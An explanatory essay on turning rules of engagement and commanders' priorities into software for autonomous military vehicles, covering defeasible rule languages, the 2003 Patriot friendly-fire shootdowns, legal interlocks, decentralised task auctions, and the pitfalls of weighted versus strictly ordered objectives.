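The governor's prohibitions are absolute, but many rules have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions. Logicians call a rule defeasible if it normally holds but further information can override it. In *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) present a language for such rules, called SLEEC after the five adjectives in the title. They developed it for civilian robots, and lawyers and ethicists helped them identify the rules for their case studies.

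One case is a firefighting drone that films a warehouse. One of its rules is:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
  unless personNearby then GoHome
  unless temperature > 35
```

The drone normally sounds an alarm when it starts filming. If someone is nearby, it goes home instead, because a loud alarm next to a person would be antisocial. If the temperature is above 35 °C, there is probably a fire, and the drone may film without doing either. Each exception is written as an "unless" clause that overrides what comes before it. A rule can also set a time limit and a fallback, such as going home if the alarm fails to sound within two seconds.

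Rules that look sensible separately can interfere with each other. Another of the drone's rules requires it to sound the alarm within two seconds if someone is nearby, and a third forbids it to go home for five minutes after the alarm. Suppose someone adds a ten-second limit for going home to the rule above. On a cool day with a person nearby, the drone can then obey all three rules only if it turns for home first and sounds the alarm afterwards, all within two seconds. Few people would notice that by reading the rules. Yaman and colleagues therefore translate them into a mathematical notation for timed processes, so that software can search for conflicts and redundant rules, and check a design for the robot's control software against the rules.

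### A flare for a silent vessel

Imagine an uncrewed patrol boat guarding an anchored supply ship at night. Its orders contain this rule: the boat may fire a warning flare if a vessel comes within 500 metres and ignores a radio call, unless the vessel is in distress. (The flare is white, because a red flare is itself a distress signal.)

| Words in the rule | What software can measure | What somebody still has to judge |
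|---|---|---|
| "comes within 500 metres" | Radar range, and whether it is shrinking | Whether the distance runs from the patrol boat or the supply ship; whether drifting counts as coming |
| "ignores a radio call" | Whether the boat sent a call, and the seconds since then without a reply | Whether the crew heard the call, understood it and chose not to answer |
| "in distress" | A Mayday call, an electronic distress alert, a red flare | The condition of a vessel that sends no signal |
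| "may" | Whether the conditions hold | Whether a flare is wise, for example near spilled fuel |

Even the measurable parts of the rule have to be written carefully. Suppose the patrol boat calls when the vessel crosses the 500-metre line and waits 30 seconds for a reply. A vessel heading straight for it at 30 knots will be less than 40 metres away when the rule allows the flare. The patrol boat has to call much earlier, but the rule doesn't require it to.

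SLEEC has no word for "may". Its rules either require an event or forbid one for a set time, so a permission has to become a ban with an exception. In slightly simplified form:

```
measure distress: scale(no, unknown, yes)

when FlareRequested then not FireFlare within 60 seconds
  unless (distance < 500 and callUnanswered and distress = no)
```

If the conditions hold, the ban no longer applies, and the boat is allowed to fire but doesn't have to. The scale needs an "unknown" value because a yes-or-no measure in SLEEC always returns one or the other, and a program that had found no sign of distress would probably return "no".

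Now suppose a fishing boat's electrical system fails. The engine stops, the radio goes dead, and the current carries the boat towards the supply ship. It comes within 500 metres and doesn't answer, so it meets both conditions for the flare. But a vessel in distress could easily behave this way, and the patrol boat has no other information. The patrol boat doesn't fire the flare if the code has `distress = no`, but does if it has `distress <> yes`, meaning "distress is not yes". Both are fair readings of the English rule, and they give different results only when it is unknown whether the vessel is in distress.

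Firing the flare is probably the better default here, because a flare does little harm and the crew may wave or signal in reply. Cole and colleagues list visual signals among the ways to find out what an approaching vessel intends. If the rule were about shooting at the vessel's engine, holding fire would be the better default.

There may also be time to ask a person. A boat drifting at 2 knots takes about eight minutes to cover 500 metres, compared with 32 seconds at 30 knots, so the software could refer slow vessels to an operator and use the default only for fast ones. The commander who issues the rule should choose the default, because a programmer could set it by typing one symbol instead of another and not realise there was a choice.

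### Hostile intent, proportionality and doubt

If the vessel keeps coming after the flare, somebody has to judge whether it means to attack. The handbook defines hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force, which troops assess from capability and intention. It gives seven possible indicators, including aiming weapons, closing to within weapon range and failing to respond to warnings, but cautions that no checklist can settle the matter. A program that added up indicators could easily count two for the drifting fishing boat, and might count fewer for an attacker who hid his weapons and answered the radio.

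Code could also help such an attacker by revealing the ROE. Forces generally classify the ROE for real operations, but an enemy may capture an uncrewed vehicle that carries them. Anyone who can read the code will learn how close they can come before the vehicle reacts. Encryption helps, but a patient enemy could also find the thresholds by repeatedly approaching the vehicle and watching what it does.

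The handbook's model checklist for an attack looks like a program. It has eleven numbered steps, most of which lead to another step or to "DO NOT ATTACK". Software could complete some steps from data, such as checking whether the target is on a no-strike list. However, the checklist combines no-strike and restricted targets in a single question, and software has to keep the two lists apart. Other steps need judgement, especially deciding whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

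Harm and advantage have no common unit. Arkin's table works around this by rating each on a few levels, but someone still has to assign the levels. A commander can set a limit that software can apply, such as forbidding attacks in which planners expect more than a stated number of civilian deaths. The handbook suggests such limits. But a limit adds to the legal test and can't replace it, because an attack below the limit can still be excessive if the target offers little military advantage.

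Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Software has to turn that doubt into a number, such as the governor's certainty threshold, and the number can mislead when fighters are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a valley are fighters, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about fighters and civilians alike. It will flag about 59 people as fighters, of whom about 50 will be civilians. A flagged person therefore has about a one in six chance of being a fighter, not the 95% a designer might assume.

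In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman argues that following laws is far more demanding than people may realise. A machine has to cope with different kinds of rules, shifts in what words mean, and what he calls global reasoning. The fishing boat example suggests why global reasoning might be hard. A sailor might guess that the boat is in trouble because a storm passed an hour ago, but nobody drafting a rule about flares would think to mention storms.

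Learning-based systems add another source of error because they may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. It is therefore uncertain whether they can consistently respect the rules on distinguishing civilians and on proportionality. The Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) reports that states recognise this difficulty.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

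In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot air-defence units shot down two friendly aircraft after misclassifying them as missiles. Three airmen died.

Early on 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot software compares the flight of each object on its radar with stored criteria. It classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the ROE allowed the battery's crew to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed.

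In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said the stored criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat in Iraq. It also criticised the ROE as not robust enough to prevent the mistake. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

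On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to U.S. Central Command's investigation, the Patriot units had mistaken his jet for a ballistic missile. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriots operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles. With roughly 4,500 friendly flights for each hostile missile, even a very low error rate could kill friendly pilots.

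In the Tornado case, the permission to fire followed correctly from the classification, but the classification was wrong. A program that applied the same rule without error would also have permitted the shot. Having a human decide didn't prevent it either, because the crew had little time and little other information. Narrower criteria or a second source of identification would have helped more. A rule to wait as long as the threat allowed might also have helped, although waiting is dangerous when the missile is real.

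### ROE as regulation for military AI

ROE can also govern the people who use AI, as Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy argues in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that international law gives no specific guidance on military AI, while ROE already turn law and policy into instructions for a particular mission. ROE can limit where operators may use a system and what tasks they may give it. They can require direct control in one situation and supervision in another, set times for checks, and make operators consult a superior when something unexpected happens. They can also require a new legal review if an algorithm develops new features.

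Rules like these avoid much of the trouble with words such as "hostile", because the machine doesn't have to interpret them. An order to use a system only over open water and check it every ten minutes is easy to follow, and an inspector can easily tell whether anyone broke it.

But ROE are issued late in a weapon's life. They could have barred the Patriot crews from firing on a classification alone, but they could not have corrected the criteria in the software. They also tend to be secret, and each country approves its own, so other governments can't easily check what they contain. The flexibility that Vestner values is also a drawback, because the authority that sets a limit can remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

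*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues more broadly that existing regulation and oversight are insufficient and nonspecific for weapon and command systems that use frontier AI, and asks AI researchers to take part in the policy debate. Vestner could reply that ROE supply the missing detail. That would be a good answer if the people who draft ROE understood how each system fails. By his own account, the drafters are usually military legal advisers, who would need engineers' help. He also presents ROE as a complement to higher-level policies, such as the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, so his case doesn't require ROE to be sufficient on their own.

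### Executing the rules as legal clauses

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture, which would make ROE both a signed legal document and a running program. The armed force would register each autonomous system and record the officer accountable for it. A planner would write the mission order in the usual format and pair paragraphs with rules for the software. Each rule would state a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice it requires. A legal officer would review the clauses, and they would take effect once an officer formally approved them.

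A program called the legal interlock would then test each action before the system took it. It could allow the action, deny it or refer it to a named person. For some kinds of attack, a clause could require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. The interlock would record every verdict and the version of the rules it applied.

The proposal uses a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as an example. A chip inside the drone runs four clauses and blocks any manoeuvre outside them, even without a radio link. When the link returns, the drone sends back its records, and software on the ground checks them against two more clauses. If headquarters cancels the mission while the link is down, the drone receives the cancellation only after it reconnects. Until then, its authority extends to the limits set in the plan.

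After an accident like the loss of the Tornado, such records would quickly show who had approved which rule, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the accident. The interlock can reject data whose origin it cannot verify, but the Patriot's software misread genuine radar data.

Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting could cause more harm than it prevents. They leave judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also accept that a person may approve a request without evaluating it. The system records such an approval but doesn't prevent it.

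Pairing text with code also creates a risk that the two don't match. The English flare rule fits both `distress = no` and `distress <> yes`. A legal officer who reads the sentence and signs the clause approves one of them, perhaps without knowing which. To find out, reviewers would have to run test cases through the code, including a silent fishing boat with no power.

Urgent changes could also take longer. Under the handbook's procedure, a commander requests a change and higher authority grants or refuses it. With executable clauses, somebody would also have to write the new code, check it for conflicts with the other clauses and send it to every vehicle.

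There is not yet evidence that the architecture reduces harm. Simulations comparing AI agents that use it with agents under existing controls are in progress, but Blycha and colleagues have not reported quantitative results. They have also left its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

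## How do a commander's priorities become numbers a planner can trade?

The river order says the villagers should use the bridge if it is usable. Planning software can reject a route through a closed area without information about preferences, but usually several permitted plans remain, and the software needs a way to rank them. Most planners use a formula that gives each plan a number to minimize or maximize. Somebody has to express "the bridge is the first choice" in that formula, and poorly chosen numbers can reverse the commander's priorities without breaking any limit.

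### The allocation problem

Task allocation means deciding which vehicle does which task, and in what order. A common way to write the problem is:

maximise Σ R(j) × x(i,j) − c × Σ d(i)

Here i stands for a vehicle and j for a task. R(j) is the reward for completing task j, and x(i,j) is 1 if vehicle i does that task and 0 if it doesn't, so the first sum adds up the rewards of all the tasks in the plan. Vehicle i flies a distance d(i), which depends on the order of its visits, and c is the penalty per kilometre in the same units as the rewards.

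A plan also has to meet these conditions:

- No more than one vehicle does each task, so for every j the values of x(i,j) add up to 1 or 0.
- No vehicle flies further than its fuel allows: d(i) ≤ F(i).
- A vehicle finishes task j by its deadline: t(j) ≤ D(j).
- No route enters a closed area.

These four are hard constraints, which the planner cannot violate for any reward. Everything the commander prefers but does not require has to go into R and c.

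A computer can check the river mission's sixty possible plans one by one, but with five aircraft and ten crossings there are about 3.6 billion. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) notes that finding the best allocation of groups of tasks is in general NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the numbers grow. Planners for large groups therefore often accept a good plan they can find in time rather than the best one.

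### An auction without an auctioneer

A central computer can allocate tasks if it can reach every vehicle. When radio links are weak, the vehicles can divide the tasks among themselves. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which does this through an auction without an auctioneer. Each vehicle keeps a bundle, which is the list of tasks it is bidding to do, and a record of the highest bid it has made or received for each task. It then alternates between two phases.

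In the bidding phase, the vehicle calculates how much each remaining task would add to its score if inserted at the best point in its route. It ignores tasks for which another vehicle has already bid more. It then picks the task with the largest gain from the rest, adds it to its bundle, bids that gain, and repeats until the bundle is full or no remaining task is worth adding.

In the agreement phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their records. A vehicle that finds a higher bid for one of its tasks drops that task and every task it added later, because it calculated its bids for those later tasks assuming it would also do the lost one. It then returns to bidding. The auction ends when no vehicle's list changes.

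Suppose each river aircraft can inspect two crossings, and a first inspection would bring these gains:

| | Bridge | Upstream ford | Downstream ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Aircraft 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Aircraft 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

All three aircraft bid for the bridge first. Each then adds a ford at a reduced gain, because it would get there later. Aircraft 1 bids 4 for the upstream ford, aircraft 2 bids 3 for the downstream ford, and aircraft 3 bids 3 for the upstream ford. When they compare records, aircraft 1 keeps the bridge, so aircraft 2 and 3 drop both the bridge and their fords. In the next round, aircraft 3 can fly straight to the upstream ford, so it bids 5 and takes it from aircraft 1. Aircraft 2 takes the downstream ford with 4, which brings the total to 17, the best available.

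Choi and colleagues proved that the auction always reaches a conflict-free assignment with at least half the best possible score. The aircraft compare bids, not maps, so they can agree on who does what even when their maps differ. But if jamming splits them into two groups, each group will assign tasks separately, and both may send an aircraft to the bridge.

The proof depends on a condition called diminishing marginal gain, which means that a task must never become more valuable to a vehicle because the vehicle has taken on another one. Travel penalties can violate this condition. Suppose both fords lie beyond a ridge, so that flying to either takes 5 off the score, while flying from one to the other takes off 1. The upstream ford adds 6 − 5 = 1 for an aircraft with no other task, but 6 − 1 = 5 for one already going to the downstream ford. An aircraft holding one ford will therefore bid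 high for the other. If it loses the first, its bid for the second drops, another aircraft outbids it, and the cycle can start again.

One remedy is to alter the bids. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses a version for satellites sharing out observations that "warps" any bid that breaks the condition, so that the satellites can still reach agreement. A common way to warp bids is to stop a vehicle from bidding more for a task than it bid for the tasks already in its bundle. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions*, by Whitten, Choi and colleagues, deals with tasks that depend on each other, such as two photographs of a bridge that are useful only as a pair. A vehicle can bid optimistically, expecting another vehicle to take the partner task, or pessimistically, only once another vehicle has taken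 it.

In practice the auction does much better than half. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that the bundle algorithm reached a median of 81 to 84% of the best score across 4,000 simulated worlds. A new variant that bids on groups of neighbouring tasks reached about 97%. The variant's own developers ran the comparison, but the result is fairly convincing because they measured both methods against an exact solution. The percentages measure how close a plan comes to the highest score the formula allows, but not whether the commander would have wanted that plan.

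### When two fords outweigh a bridge

An aircraft has enough fuel to inspect either the bridge or both fords. An engineer reads that the bridge is the commander's first priority and gives it a reward of 10 and each ford a reward of 6. The penalty for travel is small enough to ignore. The bridge plan scores 10 and the ford plan scores 12, so the planner sends the aircraft to the fords and leaves the bridge uninspected.

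The planner's arithmetic is correct, but adding the rewards means that enough small ones will always outweigh a large one, and the commander never agreed to that. A better optimiser doesn't fix this. The bundle algorithm would choose the bridge here, as the commander wanted, but only because it takes the largest single gain first and then has no fuel left for a ford. Its plan gets 83% of the best score. The variant that bids on groups could bid 12 for the two fords if they were close enough together to form a group, and would then get the commander's priority wrong.

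The simplest fix is to give the bridge a larger weight. A weight of 13 puts it ahead of both fords combined. But if someone adds a third ford to the order at 05:00, the three fords are worth 18 and the planner again favors them over the bridge. To be safe, the bridge's weight has to exceed the combined weight of all lower-priority tasks. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) derives such a constant for planning repair visits, adds 1 to make the order strict, and recommends keeping the constant as small as possible.

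The weights grow quickly as priority levels are added. With up to ten tasks at each of ten levels, they run 1, 11, 121 and so on up to about 2.4 billion. A large weight can also change trade-offs that nobody meant to change. If inspecting the bridge counts for 1,000 and losing an aircraft counts for 50, the planner will sacrifice an aircraft whenever doing so raises the chance of inspecting the bridge by more than five percentage points.

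Some preferences can't be expressed as weights. Suppose three plans are scored on the quality of their bridge and ford reports. One scores 10 for the bridge and 0 for the fords, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 and 4. A commander might want the compromise, but whatever the weights, one of the extreme plans will beat it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this as a known limit of weighted sums, which miss some of the plans that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. Weights also stop having any effect past a certain point. In *The Operable Pareto Front* (2026), which covers drones that process data for users on the ground, making preferences more extreme eventually stops making outcomes more extreme, because the drones have reached their physical limits.

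Strict ordering, also called lexicographic ordering, avoids the need to find a weight. It ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) explains how a planner can do this in steps. The planner finds the best achievable result on the top objective, turns that result into a constraint, and then optimises the next objective without giving any of it up. At the river, the planner first gets the best possible answer about the bridge, however many fords that leaves uncovered, and then uses any remaining fuel and time on the fords.

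Under strict ordering, the smallest improvement in the top objective outweighs everything below it. If another pass would raise the certainty about the bridge from 95% to 95.1%, the aircraft makes the pass, and it may still be circling the bridge at 06:00 with both fords unseen. The commander can prevent this by specifying when the top objective is good enough, as the river order does by counting a crossing as answered at 90% certainty. Strict ordering therefore still needs numbers, but a commander can say how sure they need to be, whereas they can't say how many points a bridge is worth.

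*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compares weighting priorities with ordering them strictly, using simulations. In a small two-dimensional task, a moving point had to avoid a wall as its first priority and stay off a lawn as its second. Only five of 20 weight settings avoided all collisions with the wall. The best of those five did about as well as strict ordering, with 2.19 metres of travel across the lawn compared with 2.24. But raising the lawn's weight from 3 to 10 while leaving the wall's at 30 sent the point more than a centimetre into the wall in 189 of 200 runs. One fixed weight worked well when the penalties were of similar size throughout a task, but no single weight worked for every run when their size varied between runs. A reconnaissance mission looks more like the second case, because the number of crossings, the distances and the fog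 all vary.

Another repair keeps the 10 and the 6 but changes what they measure. The villagers need only one crossing, so a second usable ford adds little once the first is confirmed. Suppose the planner counts only the best usable crossing the aircraft finds, and each crossing has an even chance of being usable. Inspecting the bridge is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Inspecting both fords gives a 75% chance of finding at least one usable, worth 0.75 × 6 = 4.5, so the aircraft goes to the bridge. If the chance that the bridge is sound falls to 40%, inspecting it is worth only 4 and the aircraft goes to the fords, which a commander who mainly wants the villagers across might also prefer. Somebody has to estimate these chances before take-off, and the quality of the plan depends on how accurate the estimates are.

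### The price of a closed zone

Now suppose the engineer encodes the hospital airspace as a soft constraint, with a penalty of 3 for entering it. A shortcut through that airspace would let the aircraft reach a ford worth 6 before the deadline. Taking the shortcut scores 6 − 3 = 3 and missing the ford scores 0, so the planner routes the aircraft over the hospital.

Raising the penalty to 7 stops that flight, but if the same shortcut opens the way to both fords, the gain is 12 and the planner sends the aircraft in again. A per-minute penalty does little to deter brief incursions. At 3 points a minute, clipping a corner of the airspace for ten seconds subtracts only 0.5. A penalty of a million would keep the aircraft out on any ordinary mission, but it then acts as a hard constraint and makes the scores harder to read.

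The limit on hospital airspace had to be hard from the start, so that the planner never scores a route through it. A limit should be hard if the commander decides that no gain would justify breaking it. That is true of the hospital airspace, but the commander may accept a pass below the minimum height above the villagers if it is the only way to get a readable picture of the ford. In that case, a penalty for flying too low makes sense.

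Making every limit hard isn't safe either, because the planner may find no plan that satisfies them all and return nothing. An aircraft on the ground can then stay there, but one already in the air still has to do something.

### Rulebooks

Self-driving cars have the same problem more acutely, because a car about to crash can't avoid choosing. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described a method they used at the car company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures, in its own unit, how badly an outcome breaks some requirement. Breaking a speed limit might be measured in seconds spent over the limit and a collision in the energy transferred to human bodies, without anyone having to convert one into the other.

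A rulebook then partially ranks the rules, so one rule can rank above another, two can rank equally, or their order can be left unspecified. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. If the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, this comparison becomes an ordinary strict priority ordering.

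For an aircraft with a little more fuel, a river rulebook might look like this:

```
1. get an answer about the bridge
2. get an answer about a ford  |  don't frighten the villagers   (order left open)
3. save fuel
```

Plan A inspects the bridge and then one ford, flying low over a crowd on the bank. Plan B inspects the bridge and stays high, but gets no clear picture of either ford. Plan C inspects both fords and skips the bridge. A and B both rank above C because only C breaks the top rule. The rulebook does not rank A against B.

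Censi and colleagues showed how much the ranking matters in a test where a crash was unavoidable. The test presented their planner with two vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was doing 9.5 metres per second with limited braking, so it had to hit one of them. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault above those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed. Both rankings are defensible, but the engineers who ran the test thought that regulators, not engineers, should set the safety and liability rankings after public debate.

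The method lets someone lower down rank rules whose order was left open, merge rules of equal rank into one, or add a new rule at the bottom. Censi and his colleagues proved that none of these changes can reverse a preference already in the rulebook. That would suit a military chain of command, since a higher headquarters could fix the top of the ranking and a local commander could fill in the rest. Rules of engagement work in much the same way, as commanders may tighten them but not loosen them.

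Rulebooks have some drawbacks. Where the order of two rules is left open, Censi's group treats the gap as freedom for engineers to settle details that nobody cares about. In a military rulebook, a gap may only mean that the commander never thought about low flight over a crowd, and the software can't distinguish indifference from oversight. Rulebooks also never rule a plan out. If every available plan breaks a rule, the planner chooses the least bad one, which is right for a car about to crash but wrong for an aircraft that could stay on the ground. The river rulebook above therefore omits the hospital airspace, which belongs with the hard constraints. Rulebooks can also still need weights, because the usual way to merge two equally ranked rules is to add them with a weight on each.

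The size of the rulebook may be the biggest practical problem. nuTonomy's rulebook had about 15 rules, and the company's engineers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in a dozen priority groups. Planning with a partial ranking is also harder than planning with a summed score. The 2019 paper did not cover the planner, and researchers are still developing search methods for this kind of planning, including the one in *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026).

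### Risk to the aircraft

A planner can account for risk by multiplying the chance of losing an aircraft by the aircraft's value. If the loss counts for 20 and a low pass in fog has a 10% chance of ending in a crash, the pass carries a penalty of 2. The aircraft's value includes both its purchase price and the later inspections it couldn't make if it were lost.

The risk of losing an aircraft affects the order of visits. Suppose one aircraft has enough fuel to visit both the bridge (reward 10) and a ford (reward 6). The ford is safe, but there is a 20% chance of losing the aircraft on the way to the bridge. Going to the bridge first has an expected reward of 0.8 × (10 + 6) = 12.8, while going to the ford first has an expected reward of 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The planner therefore visits the ford first, even though it is the second-choice crossing. A commander would probably accept this order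 because the aircraft visits the ford before risking the trip to the bridge.

Averages can also hide a disaster. Wongpiromsarn (2026), one of the inventors of rulebooks, extends them to uncertain situations in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*. Each rule gets its own measure of risk and its own threshold, and the rule counts only the amount above the threshold:

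violation = max(risk − threshold, 0)

All plans below the threshold count as equally good under that rule, so the planner can use the lower-priority rules to choose among them. Letting the aircraft leave the bridge at 90% certainty solves the same problem in the same way.

The choice of risk measure matters. Suppose three aircraft can either fly separate routes, each with an independent 10% chance of loss, or fly together up a valley, with a 10% chance that a hidden gun shoots down all three.

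| Aircraft lost | Separate routes | Same valley |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value at risk: number not exceeded in at least 90% of cases | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk: average over the worst 10% of cases | 1.3 | 3 |

A planner that uses the average rates the two options equally. One that uses value at risk picks the valley, because the disaster falls just outside the cases that measure covers. One that uses conditional value at risk picks the separate routes. A commander who must have at least one report by 06:00 would almost certainly want the separate routes too, but an engineer could easily choose among these measures without asking the commander.

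### Rewards that change with time

Many planners reduce a reward as time passes, using

R × e^(−λt)

where t is the time until the vehicle completes the task and λ sets how fast the reward shrinks. If rewards halve every 30 minutes, a bridge worth 10 that takes 40 minutes to reach is worth about 4.0, and a ford worth 6 that takes 10 minutes is worth about 4.8. Time decay has now put the ford ahead, although the commander said nothing about distance. This formula does have a technical advantage. When rewards shrink with time and the planner doesn't subtract travel costs separately, the bundle algorithm's condition normally holds, because adding a stop can only delay the others.

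But under this formula, sooner is always better. With a 06:00 deadline, a report that is useful at 05:59 may not be at 06:01. Information can also go stale. If the river is rising, a depth measured at 04:45 is of little use to a commander planning to cross at 06:00, and the best time to inspect the ford may be as late as the deadline allows.

Priorities can also change by phase, for example from image quality to speed as the deadline nears. An engineer can store a separate ranking for each phase, but re-ranking every pair of rules is a lot of work, since even 15 rules make 105 pairs. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving cars, therefore sorts rules into groups such as safety, road compliance and passenger comfort, and changes the order of some groups to suit the scenario.

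Vehicles may also have to work out which ranking applies. In *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) consider underwater robots that should put protecting wildlife first in a coral zone, but stability and energy first in strong currents. The robots don't know at the start which zone they are in, so they go to places where a joint measurement will reveal it, then plan their routes under that zone's strict order of priorities. The team tested this in three simulated settings and with five real mobile robots.

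This is close to what a military planner would need when priorities depend on the situation, but it assumes easier conditions than those on a battlefield. The zone never changes during the task, no measurement ever rules out the true zone, and all the robots share what they learn. Three jammed aircraft might have conflicting estimates of whether the next phase had begun, and an enemy might try to make them switch early. Changing priorities at a fixed time is cruder but much harder to get wrong.

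### Where the weights come from

Often an engineer simply picks the numbers, runs the planner on a few invented missions, and adjusts the numbers until the plans look right. This works if the engineer knows what the commander wants and the real mission resembles the invented ones. The 10 and the 6 would have looked right in any rehearsal where the aircraft had enough fuel for everything.

A more systematic way is to ask the commander to compare objectives two at a time. In the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, the commander says how many times more important one objective is than another, and software turns the answers into weights that add up to 1. Comparing n objectives takes between n − 1 and n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, according to *Stability of Ranking-dependent Pair-wise Comparison Patterns in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026),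 so seven objectives need from 6 to 21. Making all 21 takes more of the commander's time but can expose inconsistent answers. For example, a commander who rates the bridge three times as important as the upstream ford, and the upstream ford twice as important as the downstream ford, would have to rate the bridge six times as important as the downstream ford to be consistent.

Software can save time by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) describes such a method and reports simulated tests with 7, 11 and 15 alternatives, each starting with as many comparisons as there were alternatives. Unlike simulated respondents, people can get tired or change their minds, so the method still needs a trial with them.

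Even careful answers can bring the reversal back. If the commander says that the bridge is three times as important as either ford, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the bridge outweighs both fords together. If the answer is "twice as important", the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the bridge only ties with the two fords. The commander was asked to compare the bridge with one ford, but never with both together.

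Forcing an answer can also do harm. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice looks the same in the data whether the person found it clear, felt torn over something serious, or thought it too trivial to matter. The software may also infer the wrong priorities, depending on how people resolve their indecision. An "I can't say" button would preserve the difference, and a rulebook could then leave the order of the two rules being compared open.

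It may be easier to show the commander complete plans. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (2023) varies the weights to produce noticeably different plans for a group of robots, so a user has alternatives to choose from. Software can then use the choices to narrow down the weights. As *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains, each choice rules out all the weights under which the rejected plan would have scored higher. If the commander prefers the bridge plan to the plan with both fords, the bridge's weight must be at least twice a ford's, which rules out a weight of 10 for the bridge and 6 for each ford.

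People don't always choose consistently, so many methods treat a choice as evidence and not as proof. The Bradley–Terry model gives each plan a hidden score s and sets the probability of choosing A over B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Two plans with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, while a plan that scores 2 points higher than the other has about an 88% chance. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses a related statistical model to infer weights for two outcomes from choices between ways of running a hospital emergency department. The respondents were language models, and because earlier research had found that such models' judgments depend on which option comes first, the researchers added a term for presentation order. Staff who used a language model in place of a busy commander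 would need the same precaution, and would still have no evidence that its weights matched the commander's.

Learning from choices can also give a tradeable weight to something that should not be traded. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), a robot's software shows the user alternative paths and infers how much an "avoid" zone matters. It can apply what it learns from one task to another, so the user may never see the choice that the inference affects. In a warehouse, this means fewer questions for the user. At the river, a commander who once allowed a shortcut across an empty field marked "avoid" could lead the planner to give every avoid zone a low weight, including the hospital's. Hard limits should therefore not be learned from choices.

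*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) lets users state a soft bound they would like to meet and a hard bound they insist on. A commander could ask for a report by 05:40 if possible and by 06:00 at the latest, which is close to how officers already talk. The user study recruited online workers, who judged images after a five-question quiz on the kinds of feedback, so it is uncertain how well the method would suit a commander under pressure.

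### Tests with commanders

Published research from 2025 and 2026 appears to include no experiment that tests whether a commander would choose the plans built from their stated priorities. Defence programmes may have run such tests without publishing them. The closest studies either involved people other than the commander or tested something else.

In *Chat with UAV* (2025), 40 participants watched anonymous clips of drones carrying out tasks under three language-model systems and picked the system they preferred. They chose the new system, UAV-GPT, significantly more often than one rival, and its lead over the other was borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05). The participants judged each system's overall performance without stating their priorities beforehand, so the study can't show whether a planner followed those priorities.

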